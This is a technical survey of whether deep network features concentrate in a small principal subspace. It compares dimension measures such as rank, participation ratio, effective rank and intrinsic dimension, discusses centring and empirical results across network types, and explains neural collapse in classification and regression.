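# Whether deep network features concentrate in a small principal subspace, and what that implies under distribution shift

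## Features, principal components and ways to count dimensions

A deep neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a sequence of layers to produce a prediction. The last layer before the output usually produces a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Researchers often find that these lists vary along far fewer directions than their length allows. The standard method for finding those directions is principal component analysis (PCA).

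Distribution shift occurs when a model meets data unlike the data it learned from. The finding that a network's training features vary mostly along a few dozen directions is not enough to show that a shift can do damage only along those directions. The new data may move the features in other directions, and movement along any given direction may or may not change the output. The concentration of the variance, of the shift and of the effect on the output therefore each need a separate measurement.

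### Feature extractor and linear head

Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, cut a network in two just before its final layer. Everything up to the cut is the feature extractor g. It maps an input x to a feature vector z = g(x), a point in D-dimensional space, where D is the number of units in the penultimate layer. The rest is the linear head, which computes

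w·z + b

from a vector w of D weights and a constant b. A network that predicts one number, such as a person's age, has one head of this form. A classifier has a separate w and b for each class and picks the class with the highest score. All the nonlinearity is in g. From z onwards the network only takes weighted sums, and this is why straight directions and flat subspaces are the natural vocabulary for the last layer.

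The source domain is the distribution of data the model was trained on, and the target domain is the different distribution it is applied to later. In one experiment, Adachi and colleagues trained a network to read digits in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and then applied it to the handwritten digits of MNIST. They assume covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes, p_s(x) ≠ p_t(x), while the relation between input and label stays the same, p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x). For example, an image of a seven is labeled 7 in both collections.

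The shift vector, which is the mean target feature minus the mean source feature, is the simplest summary of how a distribution shift changes the features. Its squared length is the shift energy. The standardised shift along a direction is the shift along that direction divided by the source standard deviation along it, so it can be large even where the shift itself is small.

### Principal components

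Take N source feature vectors z₁, …, z_N. Their mean and covariance matrix are

μ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ

C is a D × D matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual units, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of units. For any direction v of length one, the variance of the features along v is vᵀCv.

An eigenvector v of C is a direction that C stretches without turning, so Cv = λv. The stretch factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance along v. Because C is symmetric, it has D mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_D, ordered here so that λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D ≥ 0. These eigenvectors are the principal components. The first is the direction of greatest variance, the second has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, the average squared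 distance of a feature vector from the mean.

The first K components span the principal subspace, and the remaining D − K span the residual subspace. Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression*, write the split out in full. Let V be the matrix whose K rows are v₁, …, v_K. Then

u = V(z − μ)

r = (z − μ) − Vᵀu

The K numbers in u are the coordinates of the feature vector inside the principal subspace, and r is whatever is left over. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of z − μ. The head splits in the same way, into a = Vw and w⊥ = w − Vᵀa, and the output becomes

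w·z + b = (w·μ + b) + a·u + w⊥·r

This expression is exact. Dropping the last term gives an approximation whose error depends on w⊥ as well as on r, so small residual variance alone does not guarantee that it is accurate.

A four-dimensional example with eigenvalues 8, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 is enough to illustrate most of what follows. The total variance is 10, and with K = 2 the principal subspace holds 9.5 of it. A shift of length one is about 0.35 source standard deviations along v₁ and about 3.2 along v₄.

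Comparing two subspaces, such as the principal subspaces of the source and target features, requires more than one angle. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until one subspace has no directions left. For example, two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space share a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the angle between the planes. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of V_A V_Bᵀ, where the rows of V_A and V_B are orthonormal basis vectors for the two subspaces.

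### Ways of counting

"The features are low-dimensional" can mean at least six things, and the corresponding dimension counts can differ by a factor of ten or more on the same network.

The crudest way to count dimensions is to count the units whose variance is not zero. This reasonably excludes units that output the same value for every input, as some do in a trained network. But the count depends on the choice of axes. If two units vary but always have equal outputs, they count as two dimensions, even though their joint outputs lie on a single line.

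The algebraic rank of C accounts for redundancy between units. It is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, or equivalently the dimension of the smallest flat subspace through the mean that contains every feature vector. Adachi and colleagues report both the rank and the number of units with non-zero variance for regression networks with 2,048 units in the penultimate layer. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, 2,041 units had non-zero variance but the rank was 76, so looking at units one at a time would have missed almost all of the redundancy. In the network trained on house numbers, 353 units had non-zero variance and the rank was 14.

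In practice, however, rank depends on a chosen tolerance. Computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero because numerical precision is finite, so software computes a numerical rank by counting the eigenvalues above the tolerance. In the example the rank is 4, but a tolerance of 0.2 makes it 3. Rank also counts the direction with variance 8 and the direction with variance 0.1 equally.

Explained variance brings in the sizes:

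EV(K) = (λ₁ + … + λ_K) / (λ₁ + … + λ_D)

The corresponding dimension is the smallest K for which EV(K) reaches a chosen threshold. In the example, one component explains 80%, two explain 95% and three explain 99%, so a count is meaningless without its threshold. Researchers have not agreed on a standard threshold. In neuroscience 80% is common, while some well-known work on image networks uses 90%.

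The participation ratio avoids a threshold:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is exactly m. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that PR's main advantage over rank is that adding an eigenvalue of tiny size ε changes PR only by an amount of order ε, while it raises the rank by one.

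Let pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ be the share of variance along component i. If two components are drawn independently with these probabilities, the chance that they are the same is Σᵢ pᵢ², and PR is one over that chance. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) also expresses PR as rank / (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the non-zero eigenvalues divided by their mean, so PR is the rank with a penalty for unevenness. In the example, the rank is 4 and c² is about 1.66, so PR = 4 / 2.66, or about 1.51.

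PR describes the spectrum but is a poor guide to how many components to keep. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a number of leading components equal to the PR typically explained 70–80% of the variance, leaving 20–30% outside them.

Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, uses entropy in place of the sum of squares:

ER = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

ER also equals m when m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), a study of brain-scan data, uses ER instead of a numerical rank because it needs no threshold and varies smoothly with the spectrum, which makes values comparable across datasets. PR squares the shares, which shrinks the small ones faster than entropy does, so PR is never larger than ER. The two are equal only when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. In the example, PR is 1.51 and ER is 1.89.

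| Measure | Value for eigenvalues 8, 1.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | 4 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 2 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 1.51 |
| Effective rank (from eigenvalues) | 1.89 |
| Total variance ÷ largest eigenvalue | 1.25 |

*Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) reports the summary in the last row alongside numerical rank and entropy effective rank, because a covariance can have many directions with non-zero variance and still be well approximated by one of much lower rank.

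The names are not used consistently. *Differential Functionalism* uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio. Papers that use the term for the entropy formula also differ in what they apply the formula to. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* uses the eigenvalues of the centred covariance, whereas *OpticalRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, uses the singular values of the feature matrix. The singular values of a centred feature matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, and taking square roots flattens the spectrum. For the four eigenvalues above, using their square roots instead raises the effective rank from 1.89 to 3.01. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) lists both conventions as legitimate extensions of the same idea. Here, effective rank always means the entropy formula applied to the covariance eigenvalues.

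Sample size matters as well. N feature vectors can never produce a covariance of rank above N − 1, and the smoother measures suffer from a milder form of the same problem. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio of a sample of P inputs and Q units:

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

The Q term matters to neuroscientists, who record only a fraction of the neurons in a brain region. In an artificial network, every unit can be measured, so only the inputs are a sample. If the true participation ratio is 50, a hundred inputs would give roughly 33, and ten thousand would give 49.8. A low participation ratio from a small test set may therefore reflect the test set more than the network. Chun and colleagues also give an estimator that removes most of this bias.

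### Intrinsic dimension and curved sets

All the measures so far are linear, meaning they count straight directions. Intrinsic dimension is instead the number of continuous variables needed to specify a point on the set where the features lie, whether that set is flat or curved. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) illustrates this with a ring. A single angle locates any point on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one. A flat ring occupies two linear dimensions, but a warped one can occupy arbitrarily many.

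It is easy to build an extreme case. Let t run uniformly from 0 to 2π and set

z(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

This is a closed curve in 100 dimensions. Each coordinate has variance ½ and no two coordinates correlate, so the covariance is ½ times the identity matrix and all 100 eigenvalues are equal. The rank, the participation ratio and the effective rank are therefore all 100, and capturing 90% of the variance takes 90 components. Yet the curve has only one degree of freedom, so a small intrinsic dimension does not guarantee a small principal subspace.

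Conversely, a set that lies entirely inside a K-dimensional subspace has intrinsic dimension at most K. This bound may not hold if the subspace contains only most of the variance. Gaussian data with the four eigenvalues of the example fill all four dimensions, so their intrinsic dimension is 4 even though their participation ratio is 1.51.

The formal definition that Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, adopt looks at how much probability falls within a small distance ρ of a point z:

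d(z) = lim (ρ→0) log Prob(ball of radius ρ around z) / log ρ

On a line that probability shrinks in proportion to ρ, on a surface in proportion to ρ², and d recovers the exponent. Nobody can take the limit with finite data, so estimators work from distances between neighbours. The popular TwoNN method measures, for each point, the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the density of points is roughly constant at that scale, the ratio m follows the distribution d·m^−(d+1) for m ≥ 1, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is

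d = N / Σᵢ log mᵢ

In high dimensions the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, the logarithms are small, and d comes out large.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to image classifiers and compared it with PCA. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 units, TwoNN estimated about 18 dimensions, while PCA needed about 200 components to explain 90% of the variance. They ran PCA on the correlation matrix, which puts every unit on the same scale, and report that the raw covariance gave qualitatively similar results. They attribute the gap to curvature. To test this, they generated Gaussian data with the same covariance and found that its TwoNN estimate was two orders of magnitude higher, so the covariance alone cannot explain the low estimate for the real data.

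However, the size of the gap is a poor measure of how curved the features are. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) measured curvature directly in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The relative gap was high throughout the first two layers, but curvature was low in the first and much higher in the second.

There is also a more basic reason to doubt the figure of 18. Schulte and Rügamer observe that almost every standard layer is a Lipschitz map, which cannot stretch distances by more than a fixed factor, and they prove that such a map cannot raise the pointwise dimension. The true intrinsic dimension therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet the published estimates rise through the early layers before falling, and Schulte and Rügamer found early rises in language models too. The estimators are therefore not tracking the true dimension, even up to a constant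 bias. It seems safest to treat a TwoNN value as a statistic about neighbour distances that may well be informative, not as a count of variables.

Their theorem does not constrain the linear measures. The curve above is a Lipschitz image of a straight segment, yet the map raises the participation ratio from 1 to 100. The linear measures are also the relevant ones for a linear head, since w can point along any of those 100 directions. However, *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) argues that the features of trained networks may be highly curved and still lie in a low-dimensional subspace that PCA can find. A subspace of 200 dimensions, for example, is small relative to a layer of 4,096 units.

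### Why centring matters

PCA subtracts the mean before doing anything else. Much software computes principal components through a singular value decomposition of the feature matrix, which does not subtract the mean unless the user does so first. Without that step the decomposition describes a different matrix. Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, sets out the relation:

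M = C + μμᵀ

Here M is the average of zzᵀ, the uncentred counterpart of the covariance. It equals the covariance plus a term that adds the squared length of the mean to the variance along the mean's direction.

The effect can be large. In the example with four eigenvalues, if the mean has squared length 90 and points along v₄, the direction in which the features vary least, then the eigenvalues of M are 90.1, 8, 1.5 and 0.4. The first singular vector is now v₄. Software that doesn't subtract the mean would report that v₄ explains 90% of the variance, when it actually explains 1%. The top two singular vectors would appear to explain 98% but actually explain 81%.

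How long must the mean be to take over? Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, give a sufficient condition. In terms of covariance eigenvalues, the cosine between the first uncentred singular vector and the mean is at least 1 − ε whenever

‖μ‖² ≥ (λ₁ − λ_D) / (1 − (1 − ε)²)

In the example, a mean with a squared length of about 400 guarantees a cosine of 0.99 between the mean and the first uncentred component, whatever the mean's direction. Real data often seem to behave this way. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that in practice the first uncentred component is almost collinear with the mean.

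A common shortcut is to skip centring, discard the first singular vector and keep the next K. This works when the features vary little in the direction of the mean. Kim and You show that if the mean points along the first principal direction, v₁, the centred and uncentred decompositions have the same directions. The shortcut then discards the most important one. Subtracting the mean avoids this problem and takes little computation.

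Centring is especially important for network features. Many networks end their feature extractor with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so every feature is non-negative and the mean is usually far from the origin. In *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021) decomposed the feature matrices of ResNet-50 classifiers and found that the first singular vector accounted for more than 50% of the "explained variance" and the second for less than 10%. Their procedure includes no explicit centring step. If they did not centre the features, an unknown part of the first vector's share comes from the mean, and the figure is weak evidence that the features vary along one dominant direction. Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *No Free Efficiency* by computing participation ratios from the covariance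 of centred penultimate-layer features.

With two domains, we must also choose which mean to subtract. Adachi and colleagues subtract the source mean from both the source and target features. Subtracting each domain's own mean would centre both sets of features at the origin and erase the shift vector.

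## How concentrated the features of trained networks are

### Regression networks

Networks that predict a single number give some of the clearest cases of concentration. Adachi and colleagues trained such networks, then counted the active units (those with non-zero variance) and computed the rank of the feature covariance. Their image models were ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers, with 2,048 units in the penultimate layer. They trained a ResNet-26 from scratch to read the digits in SVHN. They also took ResNet-50s pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained them to estimate age from the faces in UTKFace, or one of three head angles from the images in Biwi Kinect. For California Housing, a table of house prices, they used a five-layer network with 100 units per hidden layer. They also trained classifiers on the same data, dividing any continuous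 labels into classes.

| Dataset | Active units, regression | Rank, regression | Active units, classification | Rank, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 353 | 14 | 1,946 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 561 | 50 | 1,521 | 86 |
| UTKFace | 2,041 | 76 | 2,048 | 1,471 |
| Biwi Kinect (average) | 713 | 34.5 | 2,048 | 277 |
| California Housing (100 units) | 45 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

The regression networks have low feature ranks because many units are inactive and many active units are redundant. A ReLU unit always outputs zero if its input is negative for every image, and Adachi and colleagues attribute the many units without variance to ReLU. In the SVHN network, 1,695 of the 2,048 units are inactive. In the UTKFace age network, redundancy between active units accounts for almost all of the reduction. There are about 25 active units per dimension of the feature subspace for SVHN, 27 for UTKFace,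 21 for Biwi Kinect and 1.1 for California Housing.

Adachi and colleagues suggest that California Housing is different because its small network has little capacity relative to the difficulty of the task, whereas a ResNet-26 has plenty of capacity for reading digits. This is a guess, and the comparison changes the architecture, width and type of data at once. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals, is harder than SVHN and gives a higher rank, which is consistent with their explanation. However, the part about capacity is hard to reconcile with their result for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer considerably larger than a ResNet-26, which they trained on the same SVHN regression task. All 768 of its units were active, because no ReLU follows its last layer. The rank was 503, so a large network on an easy task can still have features that span about two thirds of the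 available dimensions.

The number of outputs also seems to affect the rank. When a ResNet-50 predicted all three head angles in Biwi Kinect, the rank was 134 after training on men and 132 after training on women. Three separate subspaces, each of the average size for a single angle, would have only about 104 dimensions in total.

### Classifiers

In every row of the table, the classifier has the higher rank. The difference is most striking on UTKFace, where the age regressor's features have rank 76 and the classifier's have rank 1,471 on the same faces, although nearly all units are active in both networks. Rank counts a direction with almost no variance the same as any other, so this does not show that the variance of the classifier's features is spread over 1,471 directions. Still, the classifier's features are clearly not confined to a few dozen directions in the strict sense that the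 age regressor's are.

Liu and colleagues reported much stronger concentration in 2021, but the large share they found for the first singular direction probably includes the mean. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), and their appendix has a breakdown that allows a rough correction. The first direction holds 56.74% of the total, the first ten hold 98.87%, and the eleventh adds only 0.09%. If the first direction is simply the mean and the features do not vary along it, the next nine directions hold 97% of the actual variance, in shares between 7% and 19%, and the participation ratio is about 8.6 instead of 2.9. The features would then be highly concentrated, but in nine directions rather than one. Nine directions are also expected for a ten-class classifier whose features sit close to their class means (a pattern called neural collapse), because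 ten points span at most nine dimensions around their common mean.

The same problem affects the study's main conclusion, that networks trained on the same data share a principal direction whatever their architecture. To compare two networks, Liu and colleagues took the coordinates of all the images along each network's first direction and computed the cosine between the two lists. They found cosines close to 1 between classifiers, autoencoders (networks that learn to reconstruct their input) and networks trained without labels. But if the first direction is close to the mean, every image has a similar positive coordinate along it, and any two such lists have a high cosine. For example, if the coordinates vary by 10% around their average, the cosine is about 0.99 even when the variations in the two networks are unrelated. Liu and colleagues checked that the coordinates are not all identical,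 but nearly equal coordinates are enough to produce a high cosine. They did not find similar agreement for the second to sixth directions.

*Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* examines how many principal components a classifier needs, rather than how many account for the variance. The researchers used a ResNet-18 with 92.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. At each of its eight residual blocks, they standardised the activations, projected them onto the first d principal components and trained three simple classifiers on the projections. One classifier took a vote among the ten nearest training images, one picked the nearest class mean, and the third was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with flat boundaries.

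About 100 components were enough for the first two classifiers at every block. Adding more did not change the class-mean classifier's accuracy and lowered the nearest-neighbour classifier's in the early blocks. From the fifth block on, all three classifiers matched the full network's accuracy with ten components or fewer. In this later half of the network, the components needed to reach 90% of the best accuracy held only 20–40% of the variance.

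Unlike the other two methods, the SVM kept gaining accuracy in the first four blocks as the researchers added components, up to the full space. Directions with little variance therefore contained information about the class that a linear method could use and the other two methods could not. Because a network's head is also linear, this matters for any argument that infers a direction's effect on the output from its variance. The effect disappeared in the later blocks, at least for images from the training distribution.

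More recently, Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks of different widths on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The first two of the nine hidden layers always had 2,048 units, and the other seven had between 64 and 4,096. In the last hidden layer, the number of significant directions was between 12 and 14 at every width. In the widest network, this number fell from 1,009 in the second hidden layer to 59 in the third and 22 in the fourth, and was between 12 and 15 in the remaining layers.

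Li and Xu define effective rank in their own way, using uncentred features scaled by the size of the network's weights. Their absolute numbers are therefore not comparable with anyone else's, but it is informative that their effective rank does not grow with width.

Their results for ResNets on CIFAR-10 are much weaker evidence. The last layer has an effective rank of 8 out of 64 in all six networks, which range from 20 to 110 layers deep. But to save memory, Li and Xu computed these ranks from a random projection of the features to one eighth of their original dimension. This leaves 8 dimensions for a 64-unit layer, so the procedure could not return a rank above 8, and the true rank could be anywhere from 8 to 64. The scaling also produces inconsistent ranks for the input images, 384 for the shallowest network and 0 for the deepest, although the images come from the same dataset.

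### Vision transformers and self-supervised encoders

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each patch. Many models add a token, usually called CLS, that summarises the whole image. The linear head normally receives either the CLS token or the average of the patch tokens, so measuring individual patch tokens is not the same as measuring feature vectors in the sense used here.

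In the broadest survey, *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch*, Tian, Xu and Li (2025) passed 1,000 ImageNet images through each of 14 transformers and analyzed the patch tokens from the last layer. They measured how many directions each image needs when it has its own set, and then how many a single set shared by all images needs. Their criterion is strict, requiring the directions to preserve 95% of the tokens' squared length for about 99% of the images.

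| Model | Training | Width | Own directions for each image | Shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | Labels | 384 | 89 | 324 |
| ViT-Large | Labels | 1,024 | 39 | 694 |
| ViT-Large (DINOv2) | Self-supervised | 1,024 | 93 | 813 |
| ViT-Large (CLIP) | Images and text | 1,024 | 89 | 713 |
| ViT-Large (MAE) | Self-supervised | 1,024 | 38 | 268 |

Self-supervised models learn from images without labels. DINOv2 learns to give similar outputs for different views of an image, while MAE learns to fill in hidden patches. CLIP learns from images and text together.

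For most of these models, the shared subspace has to contain between two thirds and four fifths of the dimensions. A single image needs far fewer, but the dimensions it needs differ from image to image. These results are probably the best evidence that strong concentration is not universal. They also show that a study can easily find strong concentration if it looks at one image at a time.

The mean of their tokens may explain why the MAE models look like an exception. Tian and colleagues did not centre the tokens, and in all three MAE models a single direction was enough to preserve 80% of the squared length. A long mean vector would produce this result. Going from 80% to 95% takes hundreds more directions, which would be unexpected if the tokens varied along only a few.

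*RePack then Refine* (2025) reports that about 32 components hold 77% of the variance in patch tokens from DINOv3-B, a later self-supervised model of width 768. This looks much more concentrated than the DINOv2 model of the same width, where Tian and colleagues needed 384 shared directions to reach 80%. The two results could both be right, because *RePack then Refine* centres the tokens and reports a share of the total variance, whereas Tian and colleagues' criterion depends on the images that fit the shared subspace worst. *RePack then Refine* also defines its feature matrix as having one row per patch position, which would describe a single image, though the text refers to the whole ImageNet validation set. If the figure is for single images, a difference like this would be expected.

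Fewer measurements exist for whole-image tokens, and they suggest stronger concentration. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses images with known underlying factors and measures only the part of the feature variance that these factors can predict. For the CLS token of DINOv3-B/16, the top 17 components contain 90% of that part. Five copies of the network with random weights needed between 55 and 59 components. At least in this case, training concentrated the predictable part more than the architecture alone would, but the measurement doesn't cover the rest of the variance.

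Another way to test for unneeded directions is to remove some and see whether accuracy falls. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026) did this with the 384-dimensional features of a small DINOv2 model on Tiny ImageNet. A classifier trained on the first 199 principal components reached 79.83% accuracy, compared with 78.25% for one trained on all 384 dimensions. The low-variance half of the space therefore slightly reduced accuracy on this dataset, although the 199 components kept are still many more than a few dozen.

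The training objective also affects how concentrated features are. Some self-supervised methods reward spread directly, because a network trained to give similar outputs for two views of an image could otherwise give the same output for every image. *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication* (Zaher, Moummad and colleagues, 2026) combines such a reward with predicting binary codes, and reports that the resulting features are more balanced and less correlated. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026), three of the four pretrained encoders lost effective rank at intermediate or later depths when fine-tuned to detect Alzheimer's disease. The fourth, VCR-JEPA, kept a broad spectrum through most of its layers. The reduction was more gradual when the task was to detect mild cognitive impairment.

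However, high effective rank is not a sign of good features. *Manekko* (2026) compares encoders for three-dimensional medical scans and finds that one with random weights has the same normalised effective rank on brain MRI, 0.52, as one trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. This seems to conflict with the DINOv3 result, in which random networks were clearly less concentrated. But the *Manekko* estimates come from repeated samples of only ten scans per dataset, and ten scans span at most ten directions, so a difference between 17 and 55 directions could easily go undetected.

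### Language models

In a language model, the closest equivalent of a feature vector is the state of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measures participation ratios in eight base models, which have not been further trained as assistants. The paper first separates out a few small subspaces closely tied to predicting the next word. The remaining space has thousands of dimensions in every model, but a participation ratio of only 33 to 65.

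As in the MNIST networks, width makes little difference. The two widest models, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, each have 8,192 dimensions and participation ratios of 36.0 and 42.5. The two narrowest models, with 2,880 dimensions each, have the highest ratios. The choice of prompts has a larger effect. In one of the subspaces tied to prediction, the participation ratio is about 4 on one set of prompts and about 14 on another. The measure is therefore unlikely to give the same low value for every input, but all of these numbers depend on the prompts as well as the model.

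Like any participation ratio, these values don't rule out a long tail of small components. In a language model, thousands of these components can together account for a sizeable share of the variance.

Concentration also varies with depth, and different measures can disagree about how. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) finds that local dimension, estimated from distances between neighbours, falls with depth in five of seven language models, while the effective rank of the whole set of vectors rises. In vision models, *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) counts the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance for time series converted to images. The count peaks in the middle layers of DINOv2 and has two peaks in CLIP, so a measurement from a middle layer is a poor guide to the last layer.

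### Which comparisons are legitimate

Comparisons are safest within a single study that changes one thing and keeps the data, layer and measure fixed. The contrast between regression and classification in Adachi and colleagues comes close, as do the width experiment on MNIST and the comparison of DINOv3 with random copies of itself. The rank of 14 for SVHN and the 694 shared directions of ViT-Large differ in measure, task, centring and the kind of vector, so we cannot conclude from them that transformers are fifty times less concentrated.

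A low algebraic rank implies concentration by the other measures, because neither the participation ratio nor the effective rank can exceed it. If the rank is 14, the participation ratio is at most 14, and 14 components explain all of the variance. A high rank does not rule out concentration. With a rank of 503, a handful of directions could still hold nearly all of the variance. The SVHN transformer may well be concentrated by one measure and not by another.

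Explained variance also puts a limit on the participation ratio. If K components hold a share q of the variance, the sum of their squared shares is at least q²/K, and so

PR ≤ K / q²

In the DINOv3-B tokens, 32 components hold 77% of the variance, so the participation ratio is at most 54. In the VGG-16 classifier of Ansuini and colleagues, 200 components hold 90% of the variance, so the ratio is at most 247. No similar rule converts a participation ratio into the number of components that hold 95% of the variance, which is usually the number needed to choose a principal subspace.

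*On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) counts the directions needed to reach a variance threshold. To compare layers of different widths, it divides each count by the largest possible rank, which is the smaller of the number of samples and the number of dimensions. The MNIST networks need 13 directions at width 64 and 14 at width 4,096, so this method would give 20% and 0.3%. The fraction is useful for judging how much of a layer is redundant, but the count is the relevant number for judging how many directions within the principal subspace a shift could affect.

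Comparisons of spectra also have to use features from the same layer. Averaging an image's patch tokens removes all variation within the image, so the covariance of the averaged features can have a very different spectrum from that of the patch tokens. A ten-class head has ten outputs, so the covariance of those outputs has rank at most ten, regardless of the features.

The remaining differences concern the data. Adachi and colleagues computed their ranks on source data, while Tian and colleagues used ImageNet validation images. A network often fits its training images more closely than new ones, so training features may look more concentrated than test features from the same distribution. Sample size alone can also create a difference, because small samples lower the participation ratio. The features of a hundred target inputs can look more concentrated than those of ten thousand source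 inputs even if the features haven't changed.

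## Why training concentrates features

Several mechanisms concentrate features during training. Some lower the share of variance outside a few directions, while others lower the features' algebraic rank or intrinsic dimension.

### Neural collapse in classifiers

A classifier often labels every training image correctly long before training ends. The loss can keep falling after that, because the network can assign still higher probability to the correct labels. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this phase in three families of convolutional network on seven image datasets. They found that the features settle into a simple pattern, which they called neural collapse.

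The pattern is easiest to describe by splitting the covariance of the features in two:

Σ_total = Σ_between + Σ_within

Σ_between is the covariance of the class means, and Σ_within is the average spread of feature vectors around their own class mean. As training continues, Σ_within shrinks towards zero, so the features of each class gather at its mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles between each pair, with those angles as large as possible. They then form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. The head's weight vector for each class also lines up with that class's mean, and the network eventually assigns each input to the class whose mean is nearest to its feature vector.

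Let C now be the number of classes, with equally many images in each. The C centred class means sum to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. When they form a regular simplex, they span exactly C − 1. Once Σ_within is also zero, all the variance is between class means, so the feature covariance has rank C − 1. Its non-zero eigenvalues are equal by symmetry, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are also C − 1.

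In a fully collapsed network with 10 classes, the features occupy 9 directions, each with 11% of the variance. The cosine between any two class means is −1/(C − 1) for C classes, which here is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. With 1,000 classes, the features occupy 999 directions with 0.1% of the variance each, and reaching 90% takes 900 components. A fully collapsed ImageNet classifier would therefore spread its variance evenly over almost half the dimensions of a 2,048-unit layer. A 512-unit layer would have too few dimensions to fit the simplex. Neural collapse can explain a principal subspace of a few dozen directions only when there are at most a few dozen classes.

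Most theoretical explanations use the unconstrained features model, which treats the feature vectors as free variables and ignores the network that produces them. In this model, collapse minimises the usual classification losses. But *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) points out that the model leaves out the data distribution and that its training dynamics differ from those of a real network. Real networks may stop well short of the optimum. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse takes prolonged training beyond zero error, although the trend is visible earlier.

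### Regression collapse

Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found a form of neural collapse in networks that predict n continuous numbers. The features fall into the n-dimensional subspace spanned by the head's n weight vectors, which is a line when the network has a single output. They observed this on six datasets, covering simulated robots, simulated driving and the ages of people in UTKFace images.

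The case of one output is simple enough to derive. Suppose each feature vector zᵢ can take any value, and training minimises

(1/2N) Σᵢ (w·zᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + (λ_z/2N) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖² + (λ_w/2) ‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the other two penalise large features and large weights. Now split zᵢ into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has no effect on w·zᵢ, so it leaves the error unchanged, but it does increase the penalty. At the minimum it must be zero, and every feature vector lies on the line through w. Solving for the positions along the line gives the predictions

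w·zᵢ + b = ȳ + (1 − √(λ_z λ_w)/σ)(yᵢ − ȳ)

where ȳ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the targets.

This requires λ_z λ_w to lie between zero and σ². Above σ², the best solution sets all features to zero and always predicts the mean. If both penalties are zero, nothing penalizes the perpendicular parts, and infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly without collapsing. Andriopoulos and colleagues saw the same dependence in real networks, which collapsed with a small amount of weight decay (the standard penalty on large weights) but not without it. The match is encouraging, but weight decay acts on the weights of every layer and not directly on the features, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply to real training.

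Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, showed that the collapse also happens below the last layer. They tested four conditions at each layer: little feature variance lies outside the top n directions, the features in those directions match the targets, the weights act on those same directions, and a linear map can predict the targets from the features. In fully connected networks and ResNets, all four conditions held from some layer onwards.

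Collapse depended on weight decay here too. A ResNet-18 trained on driving images with a weight decay of 0.005 collapsed, while those trained with 0.0005 or less did not collapse but still had low training and test error. In an experiment on synthetic data, too much weight decay produced collapse but made the predictions worse.

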